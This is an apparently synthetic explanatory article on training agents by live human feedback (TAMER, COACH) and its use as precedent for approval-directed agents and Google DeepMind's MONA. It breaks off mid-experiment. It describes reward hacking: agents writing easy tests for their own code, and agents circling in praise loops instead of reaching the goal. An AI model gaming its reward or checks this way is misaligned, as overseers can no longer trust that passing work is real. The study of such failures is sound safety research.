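# Interactive reinforcement learning as a precedent for approval-directed and myopic agent training

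## Training agents by live human feedback, and the later proposals it may support

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person trains a computer agent by watching it act and signaling in real time whether it is doing well or badly. The trainer presses one key for praise and another for blame, or says "yes" or "no", and the software turns each signal into a number. Since the 2000s, researchers have trained game-playing programs and small robots this way, sometimes with trainers who could not program.

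The method has since become a precedent in AI safety, the field that tries to keep capable AI systems from doing harm. Two proposals, one from 2014 and one from 2025, would have powerful agents choose each action by somebody's judgment of that action, with no credit for later reward. The hope is that such an agent will have no reason to learn long schemes for collecting reward in ways nobody wanted. The older experiments successfully used a similar approach with Tetris and small robots. Whether that success is good evidence about far more capable agents is disputed.

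### Reward, return and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with a numerical score. At each step the agent is in some state (in Tetris, the stack of blocks plus the falling piece) and chooses an action (where the piece lands). Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. The rule may be partly random, giving each action a probability. After the action comes a reward, which is just a number. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with the later ones shrunk:

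return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. When γ is 1, a reward counts in full no matter how late it comes, and when γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

The discount factor γ can change which action is best for the agent. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) has an example in which the best action changes at γ = 0.6, and a two-step case reproduces its numbers. Suppose an agent can go left, for a reward of 4 now and 10 on the next step, or right, for 10 now and nothing afterwards. Left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6.

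| γ | Left | Right | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | right |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 0.9 | 13 | 10 | left |

The figures under "Left" and "Right" are action values, written Q. An action value is the return the agent can expect if it takes an action and then follows a given policy. In this example the later policy makes no difference, because the agent has nothing to decide after the first move. The value of the state, V, is the average of Q over the actions the policy would pick. The advantage, A, is Q minus V, so it measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. If γ = 0.9 and the agent chooses left or right by a coin flip, V is 11.5, so left has an advantage of +1.5 and right of −1.5. Once the agent has learned always to go left, V rises to 13 and the advantage of left falls to 0, although left is as good a move as before.

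If the agent is given the numbers 13 and 10 as if they were immediate rewards, and γ is set to 0, it goes left. It makes the far-sighted choice even though its training counts only the next number, because whoever supplied the numbers looked ahead. Training that credits each action only with its own immediate reward or approval is called myopic training, and the number of future steps that count is called the optimization horizon. The later safety proposals all depend on getting foresight from the feedback instead of from a longer horizon.

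### What a trainer sees

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes sessions that illustrate the method well. A volunteer watches a program play Tetris, at less than one placement per second, and presses one key to give positive feedback and another to give negative feedback. The experimenters have explained how the game is scored but not how the program learns.

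At first the program plays badly. When it puts a piece in a bad spot, the volunteer presses the key for blame, and the program lowers its estimate of how much this person likes similar placements. On the next move it picks the placement with the highest estimate. Blame therefore also leads the program to explore, because a punished action eventually falls below some alternative, which the program then tries. If the volunteer presses nothing, the estimates stay the same, since silence may only mean that the person has looked away or is satisfied.

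Tetris agents trained by people learned faster than the best learner without a human trainer that Knox and Stone list, but they reached a lower final skill. Nine people trained the agents. After two practice attempts, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game of the next attempt. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further. The best learner without a human trainer reached 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and showed no learning in the first 500.

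An agent's actions are harder to judge in faster tasks. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to reach the top of one, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to grade single actions. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over the agent's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Nineteen people trained agents this way. The four without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, which is encouraging, though four is a small group.

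In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) applied the same procedure to a physical robot, Nexi, and described the result as the first successful teaching of a robot purely by free-form human reward. Nexi could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. According to MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, it learned when to take each action from the operator's feedback and from its distance and angle to a marker.

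### From teaching tools to safety proposals

These sessions used TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone mention earlier examples of training by human feedback, including robotic and simulated dogs that learned tricks by clicker training, and Cobot, a program that learned how to behave from the users of an online chat world. Cobot used people's signals as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. TAMER instead learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up expected future feedback. It was meant to let lay users teach an agent the behaviour they prefer in few trials, without writing a reward function.

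COACH, or "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", came eight years later. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to learn quickly from non-technical users. Their algorithm treats human feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour. They tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 using buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller. The robot learned five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from it, in under two minutes each, including time spent checking that the behaviour worked. For one behaviour, the trainer used a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball and then using the ball to lure it to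 a cylinder. The trainer was a co-author, so the result shows how fast an expert can teach the robot, but not how well someone new to it would do.

Both algorithms were tools for letting non-programmers teach agents, and neither was a safety proposal. Knox and Stone come closest to discussing safety when they remark that a driving agent should not learn by crashing. Like the later work, the algorithms treat human feedback as something other than an ordinary reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recognizing this difference as the main theoretical contribution of this whole family of methods.

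In December 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over at length. The overseer may be a person, a team or eventually another AI system. The essay, copied on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, offers this design as an alternative to goal-directed machines, which most thinking about AI safety at the time assumed while asking how to give them the right goals. Christiano wanted an agent that would be about as useful as a goal-directed one, but easier to specify and likely to fail less badly if the specification was slightly wrong.

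Meanwhile, human feedback was becoming a mainstream training method through a separate line of work. A 2017 system learned to play Atari games from people's preferences between recorded clips of play. This approach grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a common way to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first work to resemble RLHF.

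Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", in January 2025 to address multi-step reward hacks, which are undesired strategies that earn high reward only through several steps taken together. For example, an agent might write very easy tests for its own code and then write code that passes them. MONA trains the agent only on immediate reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. It is meant for future agents whose strategies people cannot understand well enough to check. The team advised against using it on the systems available at the time, which they considered too weak and too easily monitored to need it.

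### The argument from precedent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues explicitly link the old algorithms to the new proposals in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They build on Christiano's approval direction, name TAMER and COACH as methods that learn from approval, and argue that feedback which already covers an action's overall consequences should be maximized one step at a time, with γ = 0. (The COACH they cite is Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar's 2015 algorithm, in which people give corrective advice, rather than the MacGlashan group's algorithm with the same acronym.) Farquhar and colleagues are more reserved about this link. They cite MacGlashan's group for the finding that human feedback often contains foresight, and later work by Knox and Stone for the point that an agent can maximize such feedback myopically, but they add that this research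 did not focus on reward hacking.

Neither paper sets out the whole argument, which has five premises: claims about foresight, competence, short horizons, learned judges and scale. An approval-trained agent is useful only if the claims about foresight and competence hold. A myopic agent with a short-sighted trainer, for example, would go right and take the 10. The claim about short horizons is the reason to expect that an approval-trained agent would be safer. The claims about learned judges and scale are needed to extend the argument from Tetris to the systems that worry people.

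1. Human feedback already looks ahead. When a trainer praises an action, the praise reflects where the action leads. Knox and Stone present this as an insight about attentive trainers, and their 2009 experiments did not measure it. Evidence would have to come from situations in which the near view and the far view disagree. Mountain Car has one built in, since the car must sometimes drive away from the goal to gather momentum, and a far-sighted trainer has to praise it for doing so. The trainers should be ordinary people and not the algorithm's inventors. Experimenters would also need to compare the key presses themselves with known action values, because a well-trained agent at the end of a session does not reveal what the presses meant.

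2. Maximizing that feedback one step at a time can therefore yield competent behaviour. If the trainer gives the highest rating, in every state, to the action with the highest optimal Q, an agent that always takes the top-rated action behaves optimally. Only the order of the ratings matters. Uesato and colleagues assume this accuracy in their proofs, and in their experiments the approval came from a neural network that had trained on the true rewards, with no person involved. For real trainers the evidence has to be a score on some measure that played no part in the training, as lines cleared did for TAMER. Better still would be a comparison with a longer-horizon agent that learned from the same key presses.

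3. A short horizon removes the incentive to chase future approval. An agent that adds up future praise can gain by arranging to receive more of it, for instance by going round and round a loop of behaviour that earns net praise on each pass. At γ = 0 the later praise drops out of the sum. To show that behaviour follows the algebra, an experiment must keep the feedback the same, change only the horizon, and leave some exploitable trick within the agent's reach. It must also separate multi-step tricks from single actions that fool the judge on the spot, which pay just as well at γ = 0. And it has to examine the trained agent as well as the training rule. Myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, a lack of concern for later consequences in the agent itself.

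4. These properties survive when a model replaces the trainer. Nobody can sit and press keys through millions of actions. TAMER already contains a replacement of sorts, because it goes on acting on its model of the trainer after the trainer has left, and Christiano's overseer is for the most part hypothetical, someone whose ratings the agent estimates. The evidence needed is a measurement of how far the model's ratings drift from the person's as the agent optimizes harder against them, above all in states that no person ever rated. It also matters whether the model learned from people's predictions or from what actually happened, since approval computed from outcomes could bring the long horizon back in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) makes a start in a small simulated world, replacing exact approval with learned classifiers.

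5. They also survive longer tasks, and agents that know more than their overseers. A Tetris trainer sees the whole board, understands the game and can judge a move almost at once. Knox and Stone left for future work the tasks in which some behaviour is hidden or its results come late. Christiano accepts that an approval-directed agent makes only decisions that look good both to itself and to its overseer, and answers that the overseer can have more time, more computing power, assistants, and help from earlier agents of the same kind. Evidence here would come from experiments that deliberately give the overseer less knowledge than the agent, on tasks of many steps, while the experimenters keep a measure of true success that the overseer cannot see.

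## What a trainer's feedback means: reward, value or advantage

Whether human feedback accounts for an action's future consequences depends on what the trainer's numbers stand for. A key press that the software records as +1 has no fixed meaning, so the algorithm's designer has to choose one. Designers have treated the number as a reward, an action value or an advantage.

The earlier choice between left and right, with γ at 0.9, shows the difference. A perfectly accurate trainer would give these numbers:

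| Meaning of the feedback | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 4, then 10 | 10, then 0 |
| Action value | 13 | 10 |
| Advantage, if the agent flips a coin | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Advantage, if the agent always goes left | 0 | −3 |

If feedback is a reward, the trainer is rating only what has just happened, and the agent has to add up later rewards itself. An agent with γ = 0 doesn't count later rewards, so it would go right. If feedback is an action value or an advantage, the trainer has already taken later consequences into account, so even an agent with γ = 0 goes left.

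An action value measured against a fixed target policy doesn't change as the agent improves, so a trainer who gives this kind of feedback praises a good move as much the hundredth time as the first. Feedback based on an advantage instead shrinks to 0 as the agent adopts the move. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, calls action-value feedback policy-independent and advantage feedback policy-dependent.

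Treating feedback as a reward has sometimes worked. In one project, a controller for a prosthetic arm learned from signals of +0.5 and −0.5, with silence counting as 0. It learned useful behaviour when the feedback was consistent and did worse when the feedback was inconsistent. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that if an agent adds up its feedback, the trainer must make sure the agent can't raise the total through unwanted behaviour.

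People do not seem to teach with total reward in mind. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a 2015 paper by Mark Ho and three co-authors, used a virtual animal-training task to compare two models of a teacher. In one, the teacher expects the learner to maximize its reward. In the other, the teacher uses feedback to comment on actions. The second model fitted people's feedback better, both when they judged isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. Another paper, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reached the conclusion in its title, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. These results are good evidence against interpreting feedback as reward, but they leave open what exactly the comments measure.

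### How TAMER learns from key presses

TAMER treats feedback as a complete judgment of an action, so the feedback resembles an action value. The algorithm divides up the credit for each key press, adjusts a model of the trainer and picks an action. It needs to divide up the credit only in fast tasks such as Mountain Car.

Knox and Stone assign credit with a curve that gives the probability of each possible delay between an action and the trainer's response. An action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, calculated as the area under the curve over the time that the action lasted. The credits for one key press add up to 1. For Mountain Car, where an action lasts about 0.15 seconds, the curve was flat from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds and zero elsewhere. It starts at 0.2 seconds because people cannot react in less than about that time. If the trainer presses a key just as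 an action ends, that action gets no credit. The action before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

The program then updates its model. It describes every action by a list of numbers, called features, and multiplies each feature by a weight to predict the trainer's feedback. In Tetris the features measure how a placement changes the board. With c for credit, f for features, w for weights and h for the key press, the update is:

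error = h − w · (c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …)

new w = w + α × error × (c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …)

The step size α is a small positive number. The update is ordinary regression, which moves each prediction toward the number the trainer gave. If the model predicted 0.4 and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.6 and the prediction rises. If the model predicted 2 and the trainer gives 1, the error is −1 and the prediction falls, even though the trainer praised the action.

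*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes another version of TAMER that adds up each action's share of all the key presses and fits the model to that total. It also reports that the shape of the delay curve can matter a great deal. In a later neural-network version of TAMER, a flat curve from 0.28 to 4 seconds worked well and a humped one did far worse.

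When the program picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, only the order of the predictions affects its choice. Knox and Stone expected the predicted values themselves to be wrong, because a short session with small updates does not move the model far enough to match the trainer's real feedback.

This method needs no separate estimate of future reward, because when γ is 0, an action's value is its immediate reward. Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that TAMER's model of human reward is therefore also an action-value function. This turns a hard reinforcement learning problem into a much easier supervised learning problem, where a program learns to predict labels from examples.

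The equality is only arithmetic, however, and would hold even if the trainer pressed keys at random. For the agent to do well in the long run, the model must also rank actions in order of their long-run value, and whether it does depends on the trainer. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* states the assumption that the trainer has a desired policy in mind and that the feedback roughly equals the value of taking the action and then following that policy.

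The simplicity also has a drawback for the trainer. The model records which actions are good in which states, but not what the goal is. If something blocks a path the trainer has taught, the agent cannot use the model to find a detour, even though the goal has not moved. Knox and Stone conclude that the trainer has to micromanage the agent.

People nevertheless trained good agents quickly in both Mountain Car and Tetris. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learned from the time taken to reach the goal. On average, the TAMER agents beat the version tuned for the first 3 episodes. They also beat the version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, and then performed about as well as it did. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes.

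Mountain Car is the better evidence of trainers' foresight, because the car must sometimes move away from the goal to reach it. A TAMER agent praised only for moving toward the goal would probably have stayed stuck between the hills. Many trainers must therefore have approved of some backward swings. They may have foreseen the climb each time, or they may have worked out that the car has to rock back and forth and then praised rocking.

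### The same action, praised and then punished

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more for the same praise as the agent improves. They chose a model that could adapt to this change but did not test whether it happens. Other researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on, but that might only be because they get tired. MacGlashan's group looked for an effect that tiredness could not explain, in which people praise or punish the same action depending on how the agent behaved before.

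If feedback is an advantage, this should happen to middling actions. The table below adds numbers to a three-action case from MacGlashan and colleagues. The worst action has a value of 0, the middling one 5 and the best one 10. The agent already behaves perfectly in every other state.

| What the agent nearly always does | V | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middling | Advantage of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
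| Worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middling action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middling action always has the same consequences, but its advantage falls from +5 to −5 as the agent improves. Animal trainers use this pattern deliberately when they reward a rough approximation of the behaviour they want, then stop rewarding it once the animal can do better.

To see whether ordinary people do the same, the group asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job market, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The group told participants that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided the green but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest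 permitted route. After every step, the participant gave feedback with a slider, which had labels such as treats, scolding and a mild electric shock, and the experimenters converted its position to a number from −50 to 50.

Each participant watched three walks. The first two were both bad, both alright or both good. The third was always alright, whatever feedback the participant had given. The experimenters compared the feedback for the first step of the third walk, which was the same step for everyone.

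| First two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback | What an advantage predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had performed badly before and to punish it otherwise. Tiredness cannot explain the difference, because everyone had watched the same number of walks. A trainer whose feedback did not depend on the dog's policy would have responded the same way in all three cases, so the experiment is clear evidence against the assumption that feedback is policy-independent.

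The experiment is weaker evidence that feedback is an advantage. The dog that had behaved alright all along was acting as usual, so its advantage was about 0, yet its average feedback was the lowest of the three. (The difference between −18.3 and −10.8 was not statistically significant.) Participants may have been losing patience, because the experimenters had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance and feedback on two walks had changed nothing. Or people may judge an agent partly by its past and partly by the behaviour they want from it.

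### Putting feedback in place of the advantage

COACH is an actor-critic algorithm with a person in one of the two roles. In the usual design, the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH removes the critic and uses the trainer's feedback instead. Its basic update is:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, f for the feedback and π(s, a) for the probability of taking action a in state s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps common actions from gaining extra weight because the agent takes them more often.

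If the feedback equals Q, the action value under the agent's current policy, COACH's update converges with small enough steps to a local optimum, a policy that no slight change would improve. By the policy gradient theorem, weighting changes in the action probabilities by Q raises the agent's expected return, and COACH makes this change on average.

Feedback equal to the advantage also works. The advantage is Q minus V, and V is the same for every action in a state. Subtracting the same number from the feedback for every action in a state makes no difference on average, because the actions' probabilities add up to 1 and any changes in them therefore add up to 0.

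This also makes the dog study less worrying for COACH. Trainers who mark actions down by 18 points still meet the condition if they mark down every action in a state equally, because only the differences between actions need to be right. The comparison could not show whether people get those differences right, because it concerned a single step.

A trainer also has to know the agent's current policy, since both Q and the advantage depend on it. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this would require looking inside the agent. In practice the trainer has to guess the policy from the agent's behaviour.

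### What happens when the algorithm misreads the feedback

MacGlashan's group tested how much the interpretation of feedback matters, using feedback generated by a program. A simulated agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid while avoiding a row of cells between the start and the goal. The group trained it with TAMER, COACH and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up future reward. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

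| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 for a bad cell | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor at first; reasonable once feedback also affected earlier actions |
| The same, plus 1 for each optimal action | Did badly | Did best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| Advantage under the current policy | Slow; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved in 100 episodes | Did best |

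Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. When optimal actions earned an extra point, Q-learning avoided finishing the task and kept collecting points. COACH was the most adaptable of the three, although it needed different settings to learn from the task reward.

The 29% failure rate for TAMER may not apply to the algorithm as people had used it, because the rate comes from a simplified version. The simplified rule adds a fraction of each new feedback value to the stored estimate, whereas TAMER's regression moves the estimate toward the new value.

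The TurtleBot experiment included a fuller version of TAMER. The robot was to learn five behaviours:

- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a far one
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- going to the cylinder.

COACH learned all five behaviors. TAMER learned the first three but failed to learn the last two, which the trainer had built up from simpler parts. For example, after learning what to do at the cylinder, the TAMER robot forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

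The group then deliberately made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large total, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it moved forward. One reward was much less than the model had predicted, so the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for moving. COACH does not have this problem, because positive feedback always strengthens the action.

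Poole and Lee connect TAMER's trouble with varying feedback to its myopia. The demonstration suggests that the cause is instead TAMER's regression, which treats praise as an absolute score. COACH's basic update is just as myopic, since it credits an action only with its own feedback, but it would still have strengthened staying. So a short horizon does not have to cause this kind of forgetting.

The training style in the robot comparison also favoured COACH. The trainer, a co-author, deliberately varied the strength of the praise and tapered it off as the robot improved, which suits COACH but not TAMER. A trainer who gave every good action the same score might have had less trouble with TAMER.

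### Rewards that reach back over minutes

The robot version of COACH also used eligibility traces, which let feedback affect earlier actions. A trace is a running record of the agent's actions. At each step the program multiplies the old record by a number λ, a little below 1, and adds the latest action. When feedback arrives, it changes the probability of every action in the record, and it affects recent actions most.

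The group set λ to 0.95 for feedback of +1 or −1. With an action every 33 milliseconds, an action's weight halves in just under half a second, not much longer than a trainer's reaction time. For a reward of +4 the group set λ to 0.9999, and the weight takes almost four minutes to halve. An action from two minutes earlier would still have about 70% of its original weight. Every behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a single +4 could reward nearly everything the robot had done since training began.

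This matters for the safety argument because a long trace brings back a long horizon. If f₀ is the feedback for an action, f₁ the feedback one step later and so on, the total credit that the action receives is roughly:

f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …

This is the formula for the return, with λ in place of γ. COACH with λ = 0.9999 is not myopic training, because an action can get credit from praise that comes minutes later. TAMER also spreads a key press over several actions, but only because it is unclear which one the trainer meant.

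The long trace was important in lure training, one of COACH's most impressive results. Once the robot had followed the ball to the cylinder, the trainer gave a +4 to reinforce the whole sequence of turning, approaching and stopping. TAMER failed at this, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, because it cannot reinforce a long history of behaviour. The lure result is therefore evidence for teaching with human feedback, but not for teaching with a short horizon.

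### Later evidence on the advantage reading

Later researchers built on the idea that feedback expresses advantage, sometimes stating it more strongly than the dog study supports. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, describes human feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. If that were so, feedback for the dog that was alright all along would have averaged about 0, but it averaged −18.3.

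Trainers also differ in how they use feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes research in which some people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mostly punished mistakes. These habits varied with their experience of training pets, among other things. In another study, experimenters changed what trainers meant by silence just by telling them that the agent would take it as approval or as disapproval. A single formula is therefore unlikely to fit every trainer, and the survey suggests algorithms that learn each trainer's style during training.

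*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) also found that feedback depended on how well the learner was doing. In the study, 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one person sending messages to teach the other. Teachers began by describing what the learner should look for and moved toward evaluating the learner's choices as scores improved. But this was a change in the kind of message, and the learners were people, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a key press measures an advantage.

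Newer data raise the possibility that much of the variation is noise. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined real-time scores from 50 people who watched agents play a bowling game and two searching games. Nearly identical stretches of behaviour received very different scores at different moments, which the paper presents as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. But a trainer whose standards shift would also score the same behaviour differently over time, so some of this inconsistency could be policy dependence. Distinguishing noise from policy dependence would require checking whether the scores follow the agent's recent performance.

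The 2017 work by MacGlashan's group remains a main support for interpreting feedback as an advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cited it in August 2026 for the claim that an advantage represents human feedback better than a reward does.

### How far ahead trainers look

A trainer who cares only about the next reward can still give advantage feedback, by comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour. In the example with left and right, suppose the agent chooses by coin flip and the trainer's own γ is 0. Left is then worth 4, right is worth 10 and V is 7, so the trainer gives left −3 and right +3. COACH would learn to go right. This feedback depends on the agent's policy and fades as the agent improves, just as a far-sighted trainer's would.

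The dog study does not distinguish between these trainers, because it varied the dog's past and not the delay before an action had its benefit. The step that participants judged did not take the dog onto a green tile or to the goal, so they were probably reacting to more than its immediate result. But they had already seen examples of the three routes and could recognize the step as the start of one. The TurtleBot's trainer likewise knew what following a ball should look like at each moment. Trainers who already know the right behaviour can judge an action by comparing it with that behaviour, without predicting its consequences.

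None of these experiments measured how far ahead the trainers looked. An experiment could do so by giving people unfamiliar choices like the one between left and right, and varying the later reward for going left. Left is better when 4 plus γ times the later reward is more than 10. If a trainer starts to favour left only when the later reward passes 12, that trainer's γ is about 0.5.

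## Short horizons and the reward loops they prevent

The agent's designer has to choose a γ for the software, whatever the trainer's own γ may be. Designers rarely set it below 0.9 when a programmer writes the rewards in advance. Knox and Stone noticed that every earlier project that trained agents with human reward had used a shorter horizon than usual, although nobody had pointed this out. TAMER's was the shortest, with a γ of 0. Cobot used 0.7, two other projects used 0.75, and two more used 0.9. The prosthetic-arm controller had a γ of 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

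Their explanation for this pattern starts with a habit of human trainers, who give more praise than blame.

### The bias towards praise

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated cook, to bake a cake. Participants used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive.

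The team first suspected that Sophie's progress explained this, since a better cook earns more praise. But most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Several said they thought the agent would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have stopped punishing Sophie because it showed no immediate reaction. Fifteen of the 18 participants also rewarded the empty bowl or tray on the shelf, apparently to get Sophie to use it, although the algorithm could not interpret rewards as guidance about future actions.

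Knox and Stone found an even stronger bias in their own records. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

### How a loop can beat the goal

Extra praise can keep a far-sighted agent from reaching its goal. In many tasks, the agent makes separate attempts, called episodes, each of which ends when it reaches the goal. The reward ends there too, so an agent that adds up future praise has a reason not to finish.

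Suppose a robot can walk in a circle and earn an average of 0.5 a step for as long as it likes. It can also take a five-step path to the goal, which pays 1 a step plus 10 on arrival. The returns are:

circle = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

path = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + 10γ⁴

| γ | Path to the goal | Circle | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | path |
| 0.9 | 10.7 | 5 | path |
| 0.96 | 13.1 | 12.5 | path |
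| 0.99 | 14.5 | 50 | circle |
| 1 | 15 | no limit | circle |

Circling becomes the better choice for the robot just above γ = 0.96, even though each step of the path earns twice as much reward. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to raise the bonus at the goal from 10 to about 47 to make the path better again, and at γ = 1 no bonus would be large enough.

A positive circuit is a repeatable loop of behaviour that earns net positive human reward on each pass. Knox and Stone introduced the term in 2012 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Programmers who wrote their own reward functions had encountered similar loops in the 1990s, but Knox and Stone connected such loops with human trainers and with tasks that end at a goal.

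A positive circuit can include steps that the trainer punishes, as long as the praise outweighs the punishment. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking in the garden. A dog could take three steps along the path, two through the garden and one back to the start, and then repeat the loop. In one experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 different dogs on a scale from −1 to 1. Their feedback for the six steps of this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39.

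These people rewarded the loop even though most of them seem to have understood that a dog could find such a trade attractive. When asked, 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. In another experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight rounds, and in the last round the dog walked the loop. The total was smaller, at +0.67, but 24 of them still gave the dog more praise than punishment for it.

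Loops can arise even without a general bias towards praise. Ho and colleagues later analysed the 39 people's feedback more fully and found that it was almost perfectly balanced, averaging −0.03 over all possible steps. Yet 38 of the 39 gave feedback containing a loop that an agent with γ = 0.99 would have followed. Praising each correct step is enough to create a loop if the punishment for going back is too mild.

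### Changing only the horizon

Knox and Stone used their Mountain Car records to vary γ while keeping the feedback fixed. For each of 19 trainers, they froze the model of human reward that TAMER had learned and used its predictions as the reward for a conventional learning algorithm, with 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes, and an episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

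At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance: the car never reached the goal in time during the last 500 episodes. The same happened with 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99. Yet for every trainer, the predicted human reward per episode was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

The agents had therefore learned to collect praise, which was their objective under the long horizon. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit of states until time ran out. The γ = 1 agents had also climbed the hill well early on, but they became suddenly and permanently worse at it as practice made them better at earning praise.

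This is the most direct evidence that a short horizon can stop an agent from chasing future approval, because each trainer's feedback was identical at every γ. But all 19 trainers had given their feedback to agents with γ = 0, and may have adapted it to those agents. Someone training a far-sighted agent might notice it going in circles and start to punish it.

### Trainers who can see the loop

Knox and Stone built an algorithm called VI-TAMER to find out what trainers do when they work live with a far-sighted agent. Like TAMER, it learns a model of human reward from key presses. It also plans ahead with value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state:

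V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the predicted human reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state the action leads to. The agent takes whichever action gives the highest value. At γ = 0 the second term disappears and VI-TAMER behaves like TAMER.

Workers on Mechanical Turk taught a robot, "Kermitbot", to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the robot moved about every 0.8 seconds. Trainers could use the praise and blame keys, worth +1 and −1, however they liked. VI-TAMER had the layout of the maze and updated all 30 cells about 40 times between moves, so it usually adapted to new feedback within a few moves. Poor planning was therefore unlikely to be the reason if the robot stayed away from the water.

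The experimenters randomly gave each trainer a robot with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after five arrivals at the water or 300 moves. After exclusions, mostly for incomplete records or too little feedback, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 in each group.

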